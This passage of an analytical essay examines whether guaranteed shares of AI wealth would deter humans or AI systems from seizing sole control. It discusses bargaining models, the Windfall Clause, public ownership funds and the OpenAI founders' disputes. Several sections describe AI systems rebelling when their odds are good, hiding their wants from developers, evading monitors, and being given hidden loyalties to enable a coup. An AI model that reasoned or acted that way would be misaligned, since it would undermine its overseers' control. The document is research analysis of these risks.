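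Some people hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, so that both keep benefiting. Mohseni's paper tests this hope with a model in which humanity and the world's AI systems bargain over one unit of resources. Its standard for success is only that humans end up better off than they were before AI, which could still leave them with far less than the share discussed here.

The result depends on how much output AI would lose if people stopped cooperating. Let θ be the fraction it could still produce without them. Let x_h be the share of resources that would leave humans exactly as well off as before AI, and x̄ the smallest share that keeps human workers and institutions going. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, Mohseni proves that a division can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if

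1 − θ > max(x_h, x̄).

An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most what it gains from their help. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for calculations, AI that makes resources 100 times as productive in human hands lowers x_h to 1%. People then need to account for more than 1% of the AI's output, provided that x̄ is also below 1%. Growth thus reduces the share of resources needed to keep people at their old standard of living. But once the AI can produce everything alone, θ is 1 and no division is acceptable to both sides, however rich the world becomes.

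Even when a good division exists, bargaining may not produce it. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get either the minimum that keeps them useful or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. Both can be worse than life before AI, because a powerful opponent can take what people already had. Competition among AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ.

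People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI's projects. When θ is 1, they can stay above their old standard only if they could do damage equal to more than a fraction x_h of what the AI could produce. Laws and institutions help in this model only by imposing losses on whoever breaks an agreement. A relationship based only on threats is not mutualism, since the AI would be better off without people.

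If people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on the AI giving some weight to their welfare. Limited weight can be enough if the AI's goals are satiable. If they are insatiable, the weight needed approaches its maximum as capability grows. Insatiable here means that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI compared with its value to people. An AI that wanted nothing people had could also leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then keep what they had before.

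These proofs are about a model, so they don't establish that people will lose their leverage. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, and that the harm people could do to it will shrink relative to what it can produce. New jobs that only people can do might keep appearing, which would keep θ below 1. The assumption about independence looks reasonable if robots can eventually build and supply data centres, but nobody knows how long that would take.

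The model also applies if AI remains a tool. The other party to the bargain is then whoever controls the AI, and the outcome depends on how much that person cares about everyone else. An executive who accepts a share from a more powerful rival is in the same position as humanity in the original model. The executive's past wealth won't help if the rival needs nothing the executive can offer.

Having something the rival needs isn't always enough either. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls an input with no substitute does much better. In a computed example, an elite that controls the chips and data centres stays above its old standard of living until AI is almost fully independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. The rest of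 the population comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier. The people best placed to seize control may therefore also have the most reliable shares.

Competition could shrink the guaranteed share even if most AI systems honoured it. Suppose well-aligned systems leave people 10% of their resources, selfish systems keep everything, and both kinds grow in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%. That is more than the 10% the well-aligned systems give up, so they survive, but they would not if they gave up 20%. If the monitors come from the AI population, even the 10% share fails once more than a third of that population is selfish. A larger share therefore needs stronger enforcement, preferably by monitors from outside the AI population.

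### Insurance before anyone knows who will win

Mohseni recommends making binding commitments while people still have leverage. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason even the competitors might agree. Nobody yet knows who will create the most advanced AI, and most people have diminishing returns to wealth, so nearly everyone would benefit from a scheme in which the eventual winner shared the gains with the losers.

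Suppose five companies each have a one-in-five chance of winning the whole economy, and the heads of the losing companies are left with $10,000 a year. On a scale where losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, the race is worth 0.2 to each head. A dependable agreement to split the economy equally would be worth 0.95 to a head with logarithmic utility and almost exactly 1 to one whose η is 2. A head with linear utility would gain nothing from the agreement, because a certain fifth of the economy is worth the same to them as a one-in-five chance of all of it.

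The agreement becomes harder to reach as a leader emerges. A leader with logarithmic utility and a 97% chance of winning would rather take that chance than the guaranteed share. A satiable leader with the same odds would still prefer the agreement if it were more than 97% reliable, but it would be hard to make a contract between rivals that reliable.

Companies could arrange part of this insurance themselves by owning stock in one another, so that every owner would profit whichever company won. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that investors can't easily protect themselves against an upheaval in which people break contracts and ignore property rights on a large scale. Shared ownership therefore insures against bad luck in business but not against a coup, which is the case that matters most here.

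Bostrom and colleagues would extend the insurance to power, using some set of inalienable rights to let everyone keep control over their own life. They also think fairness requires a share for people who never joined the race. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk from its development, so she should receive part of the benefit.

### The Windfall Clause

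Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more specific commitment in 2020. Under their Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate a large part of any extremely high profits to good causes. Because such profits are unlikely for any one company, the promise costs little when the company makes it.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied how the clause would affect safety. In their model, companies race to build AI that transforms society, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fastest company wins, but its AI may cause a disaster that leaves every company with nothing. The more the companies mind losing to a rival, the more risk they take. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the winner gives away part of the prize and the losers value some of the good that the donation does.

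In the paper's main example, two companies consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The model's formula gives an average disaster risk of 23% without a clause. If both companies pledge the entire prize, neither has a reason to cut corners and the risk falls to zero. Both expect to gain from this if they consider giving the prize away at most about 40% as bad as a disaster.

Once the companies know who is ahead, a pledge of part of the prize can be enough to remove the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader would otherwise accept a 40% risk and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Under the paper's equations, pledging about 53% of the prize removes the risk and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.79, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon a clause after learning how strong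 their competitors were.

That conclusion applies before anyone wins. Afterwards, the leader in this example could raise its payoff from 0.79 to 1 by refusing to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge O'Keefe's concern that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but they assume in their model that the winner keeps its word. So the clause is better evidence that companies have a reason to make such promises than that anyone could rely on them.

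The clause also doesn't guarantee a share to any particular person. The money goes to good causes, so a losing executive would receive some only if those causes included payments to everyone. The winning company keeps whatever it hasn't pledged. Pledging 100% might be safest in the model, but the head of the winning company would then get nothing from the windfall and have less reason to be content with a lawful victory.

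### Public ownership

More recent proposals would give the public a direct stake in AI companies, but none of them yet gives anyone an enforceable share. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that OpenAI called in April 2026 for a Public Wealth Fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens, about six months after Anthropic had endorsed similar ideas. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving the American government 5% of the company. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory", and a critic writing for Tech Policy Press complains that the fund would work through "vague mechanisms".

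Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more definite plan in June 2026. His bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). His office estimates that a 5% dividend would at first pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders: *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). At the same rate, the fund would have to grow about 40-fold to pay the $40,000 a year that Bostrom and his co-authors imagined, and people in other countries would still receive nothing.

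The bill would protect the public partly by having a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, use the voting rights of the fund's shares to block harmful decisions. That could make it harder for a company head to misuse the company's AI in secret. But it would also give the government more influence over AI, so the commission would have to be independent of a president who might want sole control too.

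A fund for everyone doesn't by itself satisfy a company head, who would lose half of a large stake and get back the same small dividend as everybody else. It could still make the head more cautious by providing an income if the larger share failed. Suppose the head's η is 2 and the head considers the $100 billion share only 50% reliable. If losing it would leave $40,000 a year from a public fund, while a failed takeover would leave $10,000, p* rises from 0.50 to 0.875. An extra $1,000 a year, on top of $10,000, would raise p* only to about 0.55. The fund has this effect only if people who attempt a takeover and fail can't count on the same payment.

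These proposals also can't satisfy someone who wants power for its own sake. Sanders presents public ownership as a way to take decisions about AI away from a few executives, and an executive who wants to make those decisions would lose what they care about.

### Satisfying an AI system's cheap wants

A similar idea could make AI systems less likely to rebel. Redwood Research proposes that developers satisfy AI systems' easily satisfied wants, with rewards such as a high score on a task, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. To set the reward, developers would offer the AI a choice between a sure reward and, say, a 99% chance of the easily provided thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the sure reward until the AI was indifferent, then give that amount for cooperation. An AI with only easily satisfied wants should then rebel only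 if its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their word, or about 0.89 if that confidence is 90%. This confidence plays the same role as q, and it may be low because developers have great influence over what an AI believes. The AI might also hide its wants, overestimate its chances, or have ambitious goals that no such reward would satisfy. Redwood Research therefore sees these rewards as a way to get useful help from AI systems that can't yet take over, and doesn't expect them to restrain systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

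## Evidence about the people who might face the choice

Only a few people may ever be able to try for sole control, and surveys of the public can't show what those few want. An outsider has to judge from what political leaders and heads of AI companies have said and done about money and control. This evidence is thin because most of it comes from disputes over companies and political offices, and because anyone who wanted sole control would have good reason to hide it.

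There is no public evidence that any leader of an AI company is planning to seize power. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, said in the *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he would be "very surprised" if anyone were planning a coup. He thinks a gradual drift is more likely, in which someone who wants to change the world tries to lead the most important AI project, then wants to protect their position and stop others from misusing the technology. He says this pattern has often ended in complete consolidation of power in the past. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, says Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at roughly 10%, compared with perhaps 2% without AI.

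In one of Davidson's examples, a chief executive whose AI systems do all the company's research fears that the government will take the technology and use it unethically. The executive tells the AI to make its successors refuse any government order the executive finds abhorrent. Those successors later design the army's robots and pass on their hidden loyalty, which leaves the executive able to carry out a coup, despite having at first wanted only a veto over government orders.

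This kind of drift weakens the argument for restraint, which treats an attempt as a single gamble with everything at stake. Suppose a person with η = 2 has $100 billion a year and considers a step that would raise this to $110 billion if it succeeded and cut it to $99 billion if it failed. The break-even probability of success is only 0.10, while an all-or-nothing attempt would need near-certainty. Slight scruples would still prevent the step, but a person who believes they are keeping a dangerous technology out of worse hands may have none.

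### The 2017 negotiations at OpenAI

The most revealing documents about control of an AI company come from OpenAI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 they had decided that they needed a for-profit company to pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. They spent about six weeks negotiating over who would own and run this company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in choosing messages that hurt his case.

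According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and the chief executive job. He also said on a call that he did not care about the shares personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. His own email about the board is more moderate. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. He would then have 25% influence, which he called his "min comfort level". He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose."

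On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown that control was extremely important to him. For example, they said he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he claimed to hate the job. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes.

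Musk's demands fit more than one kind of goal. Settling Mars is a goal about humanity's future, which makes it ideological, or aggregative if the point is to let many more people live. But he put the cost at $80 billion, which someone with $100 billion a year could pay in under ten months. If the city were all he wanted, a large enough share would satisfy him. The wish for everyone to know who is in charge is closer to a desire for rank or power, which no share would satisfy. His demands may also have an innocent explanation. Musk was OpenAI's largest donor and expected to put in much of the new money, and investors in that position often want to run a young company at first. He later turned down several offers of equity in OpenAI's for-profit arm, which suggests he was not negotiating mainly to get richer.

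In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Their questions show that two close colleagues could not tell what he wanted, but not that he wanted anything sinister. After the talks broke down, he said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

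Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not pushed harder on the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" The prospect of a satisfying share did restrain two people from competing for control, but it also made them slower to object when they thought somebody else was getting it. The argument for the guaranteed share is about the person who might seize control, but satiable preferences could also make everyone who might stop that person slower to object.

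### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk accused Altman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit dedicated to humanity's benefit (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). According to SecurityWeek, both men said they had wanted to develop AGI safely and outside any one person's control, and each side accused the other of trying to control it.

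Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk promised he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. It also reports Altman saying that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

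Both details come from Altman, Musk's opponent in court, who was describing conversations from almost nine years earlier. The remark about children sounds alarming, but Altman also said that Musk began by saying he hadn't thought about it much. If Altman's account is accurate, the refusal to sign is more informative than the remark, because someone who wanted only temporary control would have lost little by promising to give it up. But Musk had already described the smaller role in writing, and negotiators often avoid binding terms before the rest of a deal is settled.

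The trial also raised doubts about Altman. OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, and former members testified that they did so because of his conduct regarding "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". He returned five days later after employees protested. His return shows that a legal power to remove the head of an AI company may have little effect in practice. It doesn't show that Altman wants unlimited power, since the employees who wanted him back were exercising a check of their own. In a future company where AI did the work, there might be no employees whose protests mattered, whether for or against its head.

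Some evidence suggests personal rivalry. The Next Web reports that Musk texted Brockman about a settlement two days before the trial. When Brockman suggested dropping the claims against individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Altman attributed Musk's attacks on OpenAI to jealousy. A wish to beat or humble a rival is positional. But people write angry messages during lawsuits without being willing to risk their fortunes over the dispute, and Altman's opinion of a competitor's motives deserves little weight.

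The jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit company and then sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). A verdict on those grounds does not settle which of the founders, if any, wanted more control than anybody should have.

### Musk's votes at Tesla

Musk has been more explicit about how much control he wants at Tesla, which is also developing humanoid robots. In July 2025 he said that activist shareholders could remove him because his stake was 13%. Fortune (2025) reports that he wants about 25% of the votes, but not so much control that the board couldn't dismiss him if he went "crazy".

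He repeated the point in October, while defending a pay package worth up to $1 trillion in shares. To earn all of it, he would have to meet targets that included raising Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and, as The Autopian notes, delivering a million robots. His stake could rise to nearly 29%. "It's not like I'm going to go spend the money," he said, according to Fortune (2025). He wanted to be sure of a strong influence, though not control, over what he called a "robot army" if Tesla built one. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted enough votes for this, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". Shareholders approved the package the following month.

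Musk seems to have no use for the extra money as a consumer, so his selfish material wants look fully satisfied. He wants influence, but he says a limited amount would be enough. That amount, about a quarter of the votes, matches the "min comfort level" he gave OpenAI's founders eight years earlier. This preference is satiable, and sole control would go against the second half of it, which is that others could still dismiss him. The relevant guarantee for such a person is a secure place in decisions, and an income of any size would be a poor substitute.

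Musk's request can therefore be read innocently and almost literally, as that of a founder who wants protection from hostile shareholders and believes he is a safer guardian of powerful robots than whoever would replace him. A sceptic can answer that a quarter of the votes is often enough to dominate a company whose other shares are widely held, and that Musk asked for more than half of OpenAI's shares in 2017. He was also trying to persuade investors, who would have been less willing to approve complete control.

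### What Altman and Amodei say about power

Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. An executive who wanted as much money as possible would probably have arranged to own more of the company, so this is fairly good evidence against insatiable greed. It is much weaker evidence about how much power he wants, because someone can run one of the world's most important companies without owning it.

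In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman published an essay comparing the struggles over AGI to the "ring of power", the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts those who want to possess it. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports his conclusion that the technology should be widely shared, "for no one to have the ring". He wrote that OpenAI wanted a voice, but not all the power. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that he was proud of having refused Musk unilateral control, but not of how he had handled the conflict with his own board.

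He has kept to this position. In November 2026 he said that one of the two main ways AI could go badly wrong was for a single person, company or country to become far too powerful (TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* describes the interview). At the end of that month he and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

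If Altman means what he says, he has an ideological goal that sole control would defeat, like the person who wants every community to govern itself. But a leader with any goals would have reason to make the same statements, since they require no sacrifice and reassure regulators. They also suit OpenAI's business, which grows when more people use its products. If being close to AGI creates a desire for control, as in the comparison with the ring, even a leader's sincere opinions today are an unreliable guide to what they will want when the choice arrives.

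Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies are among the actors that might misuse powerful AI to seize power. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. He also wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

The pledge suggests that the founders' material wants are satiable. A founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion after fulfilling it, which is more than most people could find a use for. The pledge also suggests that they care about what the rest of the money can do for others. That aim may be limited, such as ending a disease, or aggregative, so that more money would always help. The innocent explanation is that the founders are generous, and perhaps also want to reduce their own conflict of interest. That is only partly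 reassuring, because a person who is generous with money may still want to decide how the future goes. Amodei's warning about companies counts for more if it leads to limits that he can't remove.

### Whether money persuades rulers to leave

Some political leaders have faced a smaller version of the choice, between staying in power, perhaps illegally, and leaving with a comfortable income. In 2006, Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese-British telecommunications billionaire, announced a prize that would make leaving more attractive. It goes to a former African head of state or government who won office democratically, respected the constitution's limit on their term, left within the previous three years and led exceptionally well. The winner receives $5 million over ten years, and the original terms added $200,000 a year for life after that.

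The Ibrahim Prize committee chose a winner in only six of the 14 rounds from 2007 to 2020, apart from an honorary award to Nelson Mandela. The first winner, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, had left office in 2005, before the prize existed, so the money can't have influenced his decision. Comparing later winners with other presidents would not reveal the prize's effect either, because the committee selects people who have already shown they were willing to leave. Some leaders passed up any chance of winning, including Paul Biya, who stayed in office after Cameroon's parliament abolished presidential term limits in 2008.

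A president with satiable goals might still refuse such an offer. The prize pays $500,000 a year, one 200,000th of the $100 billion share, and a corrupt ruler can take far more by staying in office. A president who leaves also can't count on winning, because the committee often withholds the award, and the money would not protect them from a successor who wanted to imprison them. Staying in power may be the safest way for a frightened ruler to keep what they have. The prize is therefore evidence only about how rulers respond to a small and unreliable payment, and a firm guarantee of safety might persuade rulers whom money alone does not.

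Military coups show that many people will take the gamble when they see a good chance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson counted more than 200 successful coups in the second half of the 20th century, mostly outside mature democracies. Officers who joined them often risked execution. The count leaves out officers who could have attempted a coup but chose not to, so it can't show what proportion of people in that position would try. Some plotters wanted power, while others feared a purge or believed they were saving the country. Davidson similarly doubts that Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping regards himself as a villain, and expects both to have sophisticated justifications for what they do.

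### Why averages mislead

Even good evidence about the typical leader would not settle whether anyone will attempt a takeover, because it takes only one willing person. Suppose 20 people will be in a position to try for sole control, and each independently has a 5% chance of having strongly insatiable goals. The chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The next table varies the number of people and each person's chance of having such goals.

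| People in a position to try | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Reducing the number of people who could attempt a takeover lowers the chance that one of them has such goals. It may also give each remaining person a better chance of success, because fewer rivals could stop them.

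The 64% figure assumes that the 20 people's goals are independent, which probably makes it too high even if the 5% average is right. If the same culture and investors shape all 20 people, their goals will tend to be similar. In the extreme case where either all of them have insatiable goals or none do, the chance that at least one does is only 5%.

Selection for ambition works in the other direction. Suppose 1% of people have strongly insatiable goals, and that these people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top of an AI company or a government. About 9% of those at the top will then have such goals, and the chance that a group of 20 of them includes at least one such person rises to 85%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it is hard to doubt that people with insatiable goals are more common at the top than elsewhere. People who want only comfort can retire once they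 have a few million dollars, and many founders do. Those who keep working 80-hour weeks after making billions must want something else as well. In the experiments on decision-making, a sizeable minority of ordinary people would pay for power over a stranger, and such people are probably at least as common among those who compete for high office.

Rich people may keep working for harmless reasons that don't require ruling anyone. Some enjoy the job or feel responsible for their employees, and others want to cure diseases or see a technology succeed.

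Someone who wants more will also not necessarily attempt a takeover. They would need an opportunity, would have to believe that the odds were good enough, and would have to overcome any moral objection. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of people with insatiable goals ever get an opportunity, a quarter of those think the odds are good enough, and half of the remainder have no moral objection strong enough to stop them. The chance that any given one of the 20 makes an attempt is then about 0.1%, and the chance that at least one does is about 2.5% instead of 64%. But these steps are not independent. A person who wants power badly will look for opportunities, accept worse odds and find excuses, so multiplying the averages understates the chance of an attempt.

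### Whether everyone else would stop it

The main objection to worrying about a few unusual leaders is that almost nobody would benefit from one person's rule. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who co-wrote its report on coups, discussed this objection in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Ordinary citizens would lose out, and so would many members of today's elite and people at AI companies that had fallen behind. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson agreed with a similar point about China, that generals and senior officials might oppose any system that let a handful of people at the top do without them.

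Hadshar accepts that almost everyone has a reason to resist but doubts that they would manage it. AI could move faster than courts and parliaments, which work at human speed. Deals between companies and officials might stay secret, and people might mistake a permanent shift of power for ordinary corruption. Wars or mass unemployment could also distract them. She sees little sign in history that people suddenly become sensible once they realise how bad an outcome would be. She thinks powerful people will probably be strategically trying to concentrate power, a more pessimistic expectation than Davidson's account of drift.

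Another of her reasons bears on satiable preferences. Rising returns on investments could make many rich people better off and so less motivated to resist. In one of her scenarios, the United States keeps holding elections after AI has taken over all the jobs. Technology companies' AI systems influence the choice of candidates, who compete by offering larger payments from the state. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what to invest in. Everyone receives a share, and most are satisfied with it, much as Brockman and Sutskever were briefly satisfied with their equity.

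A satisfied public would have more reason to resist if its share depended on the ruler's goodwill. Davidson reports that people worried about AI used to expect a human ruler to build a decent future, because even a very selfish person would eventually have to use the remaining resources for something. He thinks the question is more complicated. A ruler with satiable goals could give everyone an excellent life with almost no personal sacrifice, but would also lose almost nothing by refusing.
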